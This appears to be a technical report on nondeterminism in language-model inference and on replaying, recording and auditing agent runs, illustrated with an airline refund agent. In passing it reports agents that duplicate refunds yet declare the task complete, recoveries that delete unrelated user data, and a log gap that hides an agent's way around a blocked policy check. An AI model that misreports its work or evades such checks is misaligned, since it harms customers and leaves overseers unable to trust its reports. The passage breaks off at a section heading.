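A monitor gives the same verdict on the same call after the same trace, but an agent given the same task twice may propose different calls. A customer who repeats a question may get a different answer, and a failed task may succeed when an engineer reruns it. Some of this variation is deliberate randomness, which the operator can switch off. The rest comes from the way computers add numbers, and it remains even then.

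### Random sampling

A language model doesn't pick its next token directly. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can choose. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a support agent has read the words "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. (A real action name takes several tokens.)

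| Next action | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would deny the request outright in about one run in fifty.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so a sampled answer is repeatable if nothing else changes. The operator can also remove the draw by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but in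 practice it often doesn't.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum can depend on how the computer groups it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from an AI company, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

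0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding discards 0.1 because it is too small relative to 10²⁰. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

Language models are more sensitive to the order of addition than most software because they usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders. The next number above 1 in bfloat16 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0, because each is less than half the gap and the result rounds back down. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

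Errors this small change the text only when two tokens have almost the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run on the same question, "know" had 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from that point.

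### Sharing a batch with other people's requests

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but something must also change that order between runs. The operations a model uses to generate text generally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the computation has the same shape. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) and got identical results down to the last bit. The lab argues that a common explanation for varying outputs, that a GPU's thousands of cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, does not apply to text generation.

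The shape changes because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, adapt to that size. When the batch is large, each core can compute each whole sum for its own share of the requests. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one long sum among several cores and combine the partial results. This regroups the additions and changes the rounding. No information passes between customers' requests, but the same request may get a different answer at a quiet time than at a busy one. The server is deterministic if its input is the whole batch, but not for a single customer, who sees only one request in it.

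The engineers measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the answers.

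They then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The count of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it is little guide to how much outputs vary on other tasks, but the comparison clearly identifies the cause.

### Changes of hardware, software and model version

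A batch-invariant kernel may still give a different result on another type of GPU or with another software version. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes long intermediate text before answering, was the most affected. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation of its answer length for each problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

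A nine-point difference in accuracy on a 30-problem test is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Much of the nine-point difference therefore reflects the small size of the test. The differences in response length are a more serious concern, because an agent with a token budget might finish on one machine and run out of tokens on another.

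In FP32, both kinds of variation fell to zero on AIME'24 and to small amounts elsewhere. The extra digits make rounding less likely to reverse the order of two tokens, but it can still happen. FP32 also doubles the memory the model needs. Yuan and colleagues reduce this memory use with LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32.

Cloud providers can also put a new model version behind an existing name without announcing it, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*. OpenAI has offered a seed setting and an identifier that helps customers notice changes to its systems, but it promised only mostly consistent output. An airline that rents a model from a cloud provider cannot choose the kernels or control the batch, whatever seed it sends.

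### Which choices vary

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts, with four models on four types of GPU, and measured how much the probability of each of the ten most likely tokens varied. About 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent.

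Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The logits moved by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the formula that converts logits to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. Widening the gap by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but 0.99 only to 0.991.

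The variation was about the same across models, and across sizes of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but it grew with batch size. Fu and colleagues tested only models that fit on a single GPU, and they expect more variation when a model runs on several.

For the airline, this suggests that numerical variation will rarely affect easy cases, such as when the model gives "cancel" a probability of 0.999. Answers are most likely to change from day to day for customers whose cases the model scores as nearly even, such as someone who booked about 24 hours ago and describes the time ambiguously. Fu and colleagues suggest that an operator could estimate this variation from the token probabilities of one run instead of repeating the run many times.

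### How small differences grow over an agent's run

Once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then ran them again in shared batches. The two answers to a request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, the next token usually differed too, and the answers rarely matched for more than a token or two.

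When a language model's output varies in a chat, the new wording may mean the same thing, but an agent's harness interprets the text as a command. Hydari and Iqbal compare two database query fragments, one selecting customers whose status is "active" and the other selecting those whose status is "active" or "pending". The fragments differ by a few tokens but return different customers, and those results go into the next prompt.

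Suppose each step of a 50-step run has a 1 per cent chance of differing from a reference run, independently of the other steps. The chance that all 50 steps match is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Chance that a step differs | 10 steps all match | 50 steps all match | 200 steps all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.01% |

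For 99 per cent of 50-step runs to match, the chance of a difference at each step would have to be about 0.02 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, and real steps are not equally risky. An agent will almost certainly look up R123 in every run, but may decide differently about whether to refund it. Some differences are also harmless, such as making two lookups in the opposite order. But a long run has many steps at which a small variation can matter, and an agent that has taken another path seldom returns to the original one.

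### Deterministic serving and its cost

An operator could remove the effect of batching by processing requests one at a time, but this would waste most of the GPU's capacity. Batch-invariant kernels allow batching but run more slowly. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server running a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its normal kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one kernel, about 60 per cent longer than normal.

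Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now include deterministic modes based on this work. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* recommends its mode for debugging, testing and training models by reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports one test in which 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in SGLang's normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took about 34 per cent longer on average with the two faster of its three attention kernels, so SGLang's developers recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It also accepts a seed with each request, so output can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

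Everyone on the server pays that price, since all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, of which only one needed deterministic output. SGLang's normal mode produced 931 tokens a second and its deterministic mode 415. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911. It generates text quickly first and checks it afterwards:

1. The server drafts a few dozen tokens with the normal kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
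2. It runs the model again over a window of these tokens. The window always has the same size, with dummy tokens to fill any gap, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the draft up to the first token on which the two computations disagree, takes the second computation's token at that point, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results from the draft with those from the check, so that old rounding errors cannot affect later tokens, and continues from there.

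The user receives only tokens that have passed the check. The check is fast because a model can check many existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones in sequence. Disagreements are also uncommon, and more than half of the requests needed no correction. The check runs only on requests for which determinism is turned on. With determinism on for every request, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 per cent slower on the other.

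*CoRun* (2026) uses padding more directly, filling each batch to a repeatable shape so that the system can keep using most of the normal fast kernels.

These systems differ in how deterministic they are. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism strictly: with the model and its configuration fixed, two requests with the same prompt and random seed must produce logits that match bit for bit at every position both requests reach. A server may vary the batch, how it splits a long prompt, and whether it reuses results from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues varied all three and compared the logits.

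On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching logits in every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode did too with one attention kernel. With another, it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between tokens generated one by one and the same tokens processed as part of a prompt. On Gemma3-4B, both modes showed mismatches in every category of test. A user might never notice, because slightly different logits usually lead to the same token, but an operator who switches on a "deterministic mode" should test it with the model and settings in use.

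Vosti, their own serving program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and has a machine-checked proof that scheduling and reuse cannot change the logits. The proof relies on some unverified parts, including the compiler that produces the GPU code. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic one. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some parts of the network and are common among the largest models. Its guarantee no longer holds if the operator changes the GPU, the compiler or the number format.

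### What repeatable output is good for

Repeatable output makes rare failures much easier to study. Suppose the airline's agent refunds a flown ticket in one run out of 200. If its output varies, an engineer would need about 600 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again. If its output is deterministic, the first rerun with the same inputs reproduces the failure. The engineer can then change one thing at a time, such as a tool's description or the model version, and see which change removes the fault. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for this kind of diagnosis and for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

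A passing regression test is weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. If the engineer adds a sentence to the agent's instructions, this changes every later prompt. The agent may now handle the failed case correctly but get a similar one wrong, and a repeatable test of the failed case would not detect the new error.

Repeatability also helps outsiders check whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that does this by comparing outputs. A substitution is easier to detect when the genuine model's outputs vary less.

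A deterministic agent can still be wrong, for example by misreading the airline's 24-hour rule in the same way on every run. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that returned zero for every logit, and the same token every time, would satisfy their definition of determinism.

The guarantee of identical output also applies only to identical prompts. Prompts in live service are almost never identical, because they contain the customer's name, the reservation number, the date and the conversation so far. A deterministic model can still react differently to a reworded request, so the airline has to test many phrasings or use a fixed rule to make the decision instead of the model.

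Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed also cannot stop the outside world from changing. A test that repeats a whole run therefore needs a frozen copy of the environment or recorded results in place of live ones.

Finally, determinism can repeat one mistake for every customer. Suppose 10,000 requests are so similar that the model assigns the same probabilities to each, and that its reading of the 24-hour rule is a single choice. If the wrong reading has a probability of 2 per cent, sampling produces about 200 mistaken refusals, while greedy decoding produces none because it always picks the more probable reading. If the wrong reading has a probability of 51 per cent, sampling produces about 5,100 mistaken refusals and greedy decoding produces 10,000. Greedy decoding therefore removes occasional errors when the model usually gets a case right, but makes the error universal when the model usually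 gets it wrong. A universal error is easier to notice, though it may affect customers for some time before anyone notices it.

Joshi and colleagues warn that determinism makes an exploit reliable once someone has found it. If a message gets the agent to refund a flown ticket, it will keep working for everyone who copies it into the same situation. Randomness offers only modest protection, less than a limit on attempts would, because an attack that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

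### The case for keeping variation

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic output should not be the default goal at all. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a tester who looks at one fixed answer per prompt learns almost nothing about the rest of it. Let q be the probability that a single sampled answer to some prompt is harmful. The probability of at least one harmful answer among k independent samples is

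1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt each time it is sampled, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 independent samples is about 15 per cent. If the highest-scoring answer is harmless, a tester who uses greedy decoding will measure zero risk for the same prompt, however many times they repeat the test.

They would prefer two weaker kinds of stability. One is a stable distribution, in which the proportions of different answers stay the same across machines and batch sizes. The other is stable meaning, in which answers may differ in wording but agree on what matters. For the airline, stable meaning would mean that every run reaches the same decision about R123, however the agent words its explanation.

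The arithmetic is sound and is the strongest part of the case. Joshi and colleagues also present results for particular models, but they say the figures in two of their main tables are simulated, so those figures are poor evidence of how large the hidden risk is in practice.

Much of their criticism applies to greedy decoding rather than to determinism. For example, they object that deterministic output prevents a model from trying several lines of reasoning and voting on the answer, which often improves accuracy. But a server that accepts seeds can sample sixteen lines of reasoning, record the seed for each, and reproduce any of them later.

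An obvious reply is that developers can use sampling in testing and run each test case hundreds of times to find rare failures. About 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1 per cent of the time. The airline can then switch to deterministic output for its customers. Gond and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this. They make determinism optional for each request, so that audits and regression tests can be repeatable while creative work keeps its variety.

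The reply has a gap if "fixing the output" means greedy decoding, because the airline would then have tested one way of choosing tokens and deployed another. Some failures found by sampling would never occur in service on the same prompt. In other cases, sampling would usually produce the right answer but greedy decoding would produce a wrong one. The tests need to include the live settings and vary the customers' wording as well as the seed, because new wording can still change a deterministic agent's behaviour.

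Giving each case its own seed solves most of this problem. The airline could derive the seed from the case number, keep the temperature it used in testing, and run the model on a server with a reliable deterministic mode. Outcomes across customers would then follow the distribution that the developers measured, and an engineer could rerun any single case exactly. Exact reruns are possible only while the airline still has the same model, software and type of GPU. Once the provider retires the model, the seed is useless, and the only evidence of what the agent did is what the airline recorded at the time.

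## Recording and replaying an agent's run

A complete recording lets engineers rerun the harness and get the same actions in the same order, even if the model would not choose them again. Engineers can also use a recording to restart a run after a crash, but if the recording has a gap, the harness may repeat a payment.

### A deterministic harness around a varying model

The harness is ordinary code, so its behaviour depends only on what it reads. During a cancellation, it reads the model's responses, the tools' results, the customer's messages, the clock and perhaps some random numbers. If the harness stores each input as it arrives, a second run can use the stored values instead of requesting new ones. The second run must then build the same prompts, request the same tool calls and stop at the same point, provided the code depends on nothing else.

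This condition is easy to break by accident. If code reads the clock directly to check whether the customer booked R123 less than 24 hours ago, the check may pass in the original run and fail in a replay the next day. The early Codex bug that listed tools in an inconsistent order would also break the condition, because the replayed prompt would differ from the original.

The harness also has to store each model response before acting on it. If it crashes before storing a response, it can safely query the model again, since nothing outside the harness depends on the lost response. If it acts before storing the response and then crashes, the model's second response may contradict an action the harness has already taken.

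### Durable execution

Durable execution systems use recorded inputs to continue a program after a crash. One such system, Temporal, divides a program into a workflow and activities. The workflow is deterministic code that decides what happens next, and the activities interact with the outside world. For an agent, the loop would be the workflow, and each model call or tool call would be an activity. Temporal stores the start and result of every activity in an event history.

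Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through a crash:

1. The worker, the process running the workflow, dies. After a timeout (ten seconds by default), Temporal schedules the work again.
2. A worker fetches the event history and runs the workflow code from the beginning with the original input.
3. Each time the code requests an activity, the worker compares the request with the history. If the history holds a result, the worker uses it and does not run the activity.
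4. Once the code passes the last recorded event, the worker carries out new requests for real.

The walkthrough also includes a program that breaks the rules. It draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. In the first run it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay it draws 14, skips the timer and requests the next activity. This does not match the history, so Temporal cannot continue. By default, it keeps retrying until a draw happens to match or someone fixes the code. The fix is to record the random number as the result of an activity.

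*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response from an agent's run in this way, and attaching an identifier to each tool call so that services can recognise repeated calls.

### A refund paid twice

The identifier is necessary because an event history cannot show whether an action happened if the harness crashes before recording it. Suppose the harness has cancelled R123 and requests the refund. The payment service pays 420 dollars, but the harness crashes before it can store the result.

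| Moment | Event history for the refund | Paid in total, no identifier | Paid in total, with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| harness sends the request | started | $0 | $0 |
| service pays | started | $420 | $420 |
| harness crashes | started | $420 | $420 |
| new harness replays the earlier steps | started | $420 | $420 |
| new harness sends the request again | completed | $840 | $420 |

The new harness does not repeat the lookup or the cancellation, because their results are in the history. For the refund, the history contains a start but no result. It would contain the same entries if the crash had come just before the request was sent, and the customer would then still be owed the money. The history alone therefore does not show whether the refund was issued.

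An idempotency key solves the problem. It works like the key in the O'Reilly design, except that the payment service recognises the repeat. The harness creates a key for this refund, stores it before sending the first request, and sends the same key with every attempt. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves the status and content of its first response to each key and returns them whenever it receives that key again. The restarted harness therefore receives the original acceptance, and the payment service doesn't issue a second refund.

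Stripe also saves and returns error responses, so retrying with the same key after a server error may only return the same error. Retrying with a new key would avoid the saved error but could issue the refund twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises callers to treat the outcome of such a request as unknown and find out what happened before using a new key. Services may also discard keys after a set time, such as 24 hours, and would then treat a later retry as a new refund.

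### When a service offers no key

Without a key, the obvious precaution is to check whether the refund exists before sending it again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents do this. Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services including billing, email and ticketing, and injected faults into requests. The study covered nine recent models and three commercial or open-source agent harnesses over 25,930 episodes.

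When the request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way as they checked, they duplicated the action in 56 per cent of episodes, because they saw no refund and sent a second request before the first arrived.

Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this without a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose a strategy always finishes the task within time T if the first request is lost, and let λ be the delay before a completed action becomes visible to a check. Now suppose the first request is not lost but takes effect after a delay δ > T + λ. Until the strategy sends its second request, its observations are the same in both cases. It must send that request to finish the task when the first is lost, so it also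 sends it when the first is only delayed, and the action happens twice.

Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds to arrive, a harness that waited two minutes got 99 per cent of episodes right. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got only 84 per cent right, at an average of 50 minutes per episode.

Li then changed the simulated services to accept a key with every action that a repeat could duplicate. The figures below are the share of episodes with a duplicate, averaged over four models.

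| Fault | Original services | Keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| reply lost after the action | 9% | 4% |
| misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| batch half finished | 25% | 0% |
| network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key at first or changed it when they retried. A harness that attaches the key itself prevents all of the changed keys and most of the missing ones.

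A checking tool that lags behind events can be worse than no tool. The strongest models produced duplicates in 13 per cent of episodes when they had no way to check an action, compared with about 30 per cent when they could check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in the simulation. Automatic retries in the software below the model were the most harmful, reducing the share of episodes in which each action happened exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent.

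Li chose the faults, so these rates are not a measure of how often duplicates occur in ordinary service. The agent declared the task completed in 90 per cent of episodes with a duplicate, which suggests that the airline should not rely on it to report duplicates.

### Runs cut off halfway

A run can also stop between two actions that belong together without crashing. Agents that write code often put several actions into one block. If the third action fails, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent rewrites the block and tries again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined such recoveries in recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. They compared copies of the databases from before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run.

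Of 143 half-finished blocks with a clear outcome, 30 led to a recovery that did harm. Weighting for how the sample was drawn gives an estimated rate of 24.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 15.6 to 34.4). Twenty of the 30 recoveries duplicated something, four deleted data unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the damage had still not been repaired by the end. Nearly all the cases involve one shopping app, and most of the models are old, so current agents may do better.

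Keys help with only some of this harm. In a pilot of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had the model supply the keys, and the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote the code. Li's agents rarely did that, but most of them were stronger models, and they retried single calls instead of rewriting whole blocks.

A harness could instead compute the key from the content of the call. In 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries recorded, such a key would have caught every harmful action. But in 30 runs, 23 of which were harmless, it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, if two passengers on one booking are each owed 210 dollars, the airline has to make two refunds that look identical. A key based on the run and the step would distinguish them, provided the restarted harness returns to the same step.

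Another approach is compensation, which means undoing the completed actions when a later one fails. If the airline cancels R123 and the card refund then fails permanently, the harness could book the seat again, but by then someone else may have taken it or the fare may have risen. LIMBO still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer had paid twice until the refund. The harness also needs a record of which actions took effect, which it may have lost in the crash. The undoing step needs its own key in case it is interrupted too.

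### What agent frameworks do on restart

Developers often rely on a framework to handle restarts, but what a restart is meant to do varies between frameworks. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume*, using scripted steps and no language model so that any fault would come from the framework.

- CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects, although its documentation promises to resume "without re-running completed work".
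- LangGraph skipped completed work after a planned pause but repeated it after Khan killed the process.
- LlamaIndex Workflows also repeats some work, but its documentation warns developers to make that work safe to repeat.
- The tested version of pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

When several processes at once resumed a run that had paused for human approval, each usually carried out the approved action. With three processes, one "yes" from the customer could lead to three refunds. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database first, so only one could proceed. The results apply to the versions Khan tested in mid-2026, and these frameworks change quickly.

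### Three uses of a recording

After an incident, engineers can use a recording in three ways, depending on which parts of the run they repeat live.

| Use | Taken from the recording | Live | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | all model responses and tool results | harness code | What did the harness do with these inputs? |
| Fresh run | the request and the starting state | model, harness, tools on a copy | How does the agent handle this case now? |
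| Changed input | everything before the change | some or all of what follows | Does this input affect the result? |

The open-source tool agrepl replays an agent's run by intercepting network traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes its proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the network and records each request with its response. During replay, the proxy blocks all outside connections. It computes a key for each request the agent makes, finds the recorded request with the same key and returns the stored response.

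In 250 replays over five workloads, agrepl achieved a fidelity of 1.0, the maximum, and cut the median time per step by 98.3 per cent. On the tool's project page, *agrepl*, Taiwrash calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution". The fidelity score therefore measures whether agrepl stores and retrieves responses correctly. A model that gave a different answer every time would not lower it, because no model runs during replay. Five workloads are also weak evidence about unusual programs. A network proxy cannot record a local file, the clock or a tool that runs inside the agent's own process.

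Matching requests by their content can go wrong when the same request deserves different answers. The airline's agent might look up R123 before cancelling it and again afterwards. The two calls have identical arguments, but the first should return "active" and the second "cancelled". Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, avoid this by giving each step an identity that includes its history:

I(n) = H(p, k, a, x)

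p is the identity of the previous step, k the kind of step, a the attempt number and x the input. H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Because each identity depends on the one before it, a change to an earlier input changes the identity of every later step. The second lookup of R123 follows a cancellation, so its identity differs from that of the first lookup and it cannot receive the first lookup's result.

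In Pollard's strict mode, a step with no matching record fails, and the harness never calls the real tool. Syed and Silaghi ran 155 replays with a detector for outside calls and found none. In the same set of tests, a simple store that looked up results by arguments alone reused a result from the wrong history 930 times. These tests support the design, but there is less evidence from live models. In the first trial with commercial providers, only 34 of 162 runs finished, mostly because of incompatible software. Pollard also does not guarantee that an action happens exactly once. If a payment succeeds and the database fails before storing the result, there is the same uncertainty as in the refund example.

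Even a perfect playback only shows what the harness did with the recorded inputs. If the "not flown" tool wrongly returned "true", playback will return the same wrong "true" every time. Playback also does not show that the model would choose to cancel again, because it repeats a mistake the model makes once in 200 runs as reliably as something the model does every time.

Running the live model again on the same case measures how the agent behaves now. One successful rerun means little if the original failure was rare, and even hundreds of reruns would not explain why it happened. If the provider has updated the model since the original run, the reruns also test a different system.

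A fair rerun has to start from the same state, with R123 active again in a copy of the booking system. Restoring that state can fail without warning. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test with AppWorld in which restoring a database file had no effect because the program was still using an older copy in memory. Only a direct comparison of the restored state with the saved one revealed the problem.

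Rebuilding a state by repeating the recorded commands is also unreliable. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) repeated the commands from 111 coding-agent runs, and 80 matched the recording exactly. In the other 31, the first difference appeared at a median of step 26, usually because a command printed a random value or listed items in a varying order.

To test a suspected cause, engineers replay the run unchanged up to some point, then change one input and see what follows. *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives the example of a stockbroking agent. A customer asks to sell $1,000 of stock, but the model enters 1,000 as the number of shares. At $190 a share, the agent sells $190,000 of stock, and the broker's system reports success.

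Their tool, Chronicle, records what goes into and out of each function, including local ones that a network proxy would miss. After adding a check to the trading function, the engineers replay the model's recorded mistake with the new function running live, and the function blocks the order. This shows that the check stops this order, but not that the model has stopped making the mistake. A fresh run wouldn't test the check if the model happened to get the number right. Chawla and Koul also warn that a live function has real effects during a replay, so a test of the airline's refund tool could pay out real money unless it runs on a copy.

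Testing what caused the model's choice takes more runs. Suppose the airline suspects that an unclear tool description led the agent to refund a flown ticket. The engineers could restore the run to just before the decision and continue it 100 times with the old description and 100 times with a clearer one. If the agent makes the refund 40 times with the old description and 5 times with the new one, the description very likely affects the decision. Asking the model why it made the refund can't replace this test, because the model would answer without running the alternative.

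After the change, the agent may make a tool call that has no recorded result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that replays tool results, returns an error for them, so an agent that finds a new, valid route can fail. A copy of the booking system would give a real answer instead, but someone has to build it and keep it accurate.

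### Comparing varied runs as graphs

Fresh runs raise the problem of deciding whether two different traces are both correct. A step-by-step comparison would reject a good run because of one extra lookup. GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* describes a method that learns from 2 to 10 successful runs which steps matter. It was designed for agents that operate a computer through its screen, but the airline's tool calls illustrate it more simply:

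| Run | Steps |
|---|---|
| Good run 1 | look up, check "not flown", ask, cancel, refund, closing message |
| Good run 2 | look up, read fare rules, check "not flown", ask, cancel, refund, closing message |
| New run A | look up, ask, cancel, refund, closing message |
| New run B | look up, check "not flown", ask, cancel, refund, refund, closing message |

The program merges the successful runs into a graph, with branches where they differ. It then finds the steps that every path to the end passes through, which compiler designers call dominators. Reading the fare rules is optional because run 1 succeeded without it. The other steps are essential, and a new run passes if it contains all of them in the right order.

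Run A fails because it lacks the "not flown" check. Run B pays the customer twice but still passes, because the method ignores extra steps. The result also depends on the examples. If one of the "good" runs had skipped the "not flown" check on a ticket that happened to be unused, the program would have learned that the check is optional.

With screenshots, the program must also decide whether two images show the same state. It uses simple similarity measures first and a language model for unclear cases, so comparing the same two images may give different results.

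The evidence so far comes from a small test. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) built a graph from 3 successful runs and used it to classify 25 others as successes or failures. It classified all 25 correctly, but the 14 failures came from a single artificial set-up in which a software extension was missing. It was less accurate at identifying the cause of a failure, getting 8 of 11 product faults and 1 of 3 agent mistakes right.

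The paper compares this with the agent's own reports of success, which it lists as 82.2 per cent accurate. No whole number of runs out of 25 gives that figure, and the paper mentions only two runs that the agent misjudged, so the size of the improvement is unclear. GitHub also notes that the method checks the order of states but not how long they last. For the airline, the method would be most useful for checking that a run reached every required step, while a monitor with a rule against second refunds would catch run B.

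## What an audit log must contain and how tampering is detected

A recording that works well for replay may be of little use in a dispute. Engineers replay a run to find out what the code did, and they trust their own files. But a customer who complains that the airline cancelled R123 without permission has to rely on a record that the airline made, keeps and could have changed.

### Five questions a reviewer has to answer

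In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) represent the finding that a reviewer should be able to reach as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under review, c its context, ν a verdict of "comply" or "violate", r whoever was responsible, and σ the protection on the record. Each part gives one condition that the log must meet.

| Condition | Question | How a refund log could fail it |
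|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | it lists the call to the refund tool but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | it omits an earlier attempt that a monitor blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | it has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | it names the sub-agent that paid, but not who gave it the task |
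| Evidence integrity | Can the reviewer trust the record? | staff can edit entries without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues measure the first condition in two ways, because a log can list every action without recording the details a reviewer needs. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions. If a reviewer needs five fields for each tool call, including its name, and the log records only the names of all ten calls in a run, coverage is 100 per cent and fidelity is 20 per cent.

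Their example for the second condition is an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions, but not the first draft that a policy check blocked, the rewording, or the employee's approval of the second draft. Without those steps, a reviewer can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the rule. Such a gap is also hard to notice, because a log without an approval looks the same whether nobody approved the email or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

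The five conditions follow from the form of the finding, so they are only as complete as that form. Nian and colleagues do not formally prove that five are enough or explain how much coverage or fidelity a given system needs. They have not yet used this method for a complete audit of a working system.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the airline requires a supervisor to approve any refund over 300 dollars, and its refund log looks like this:

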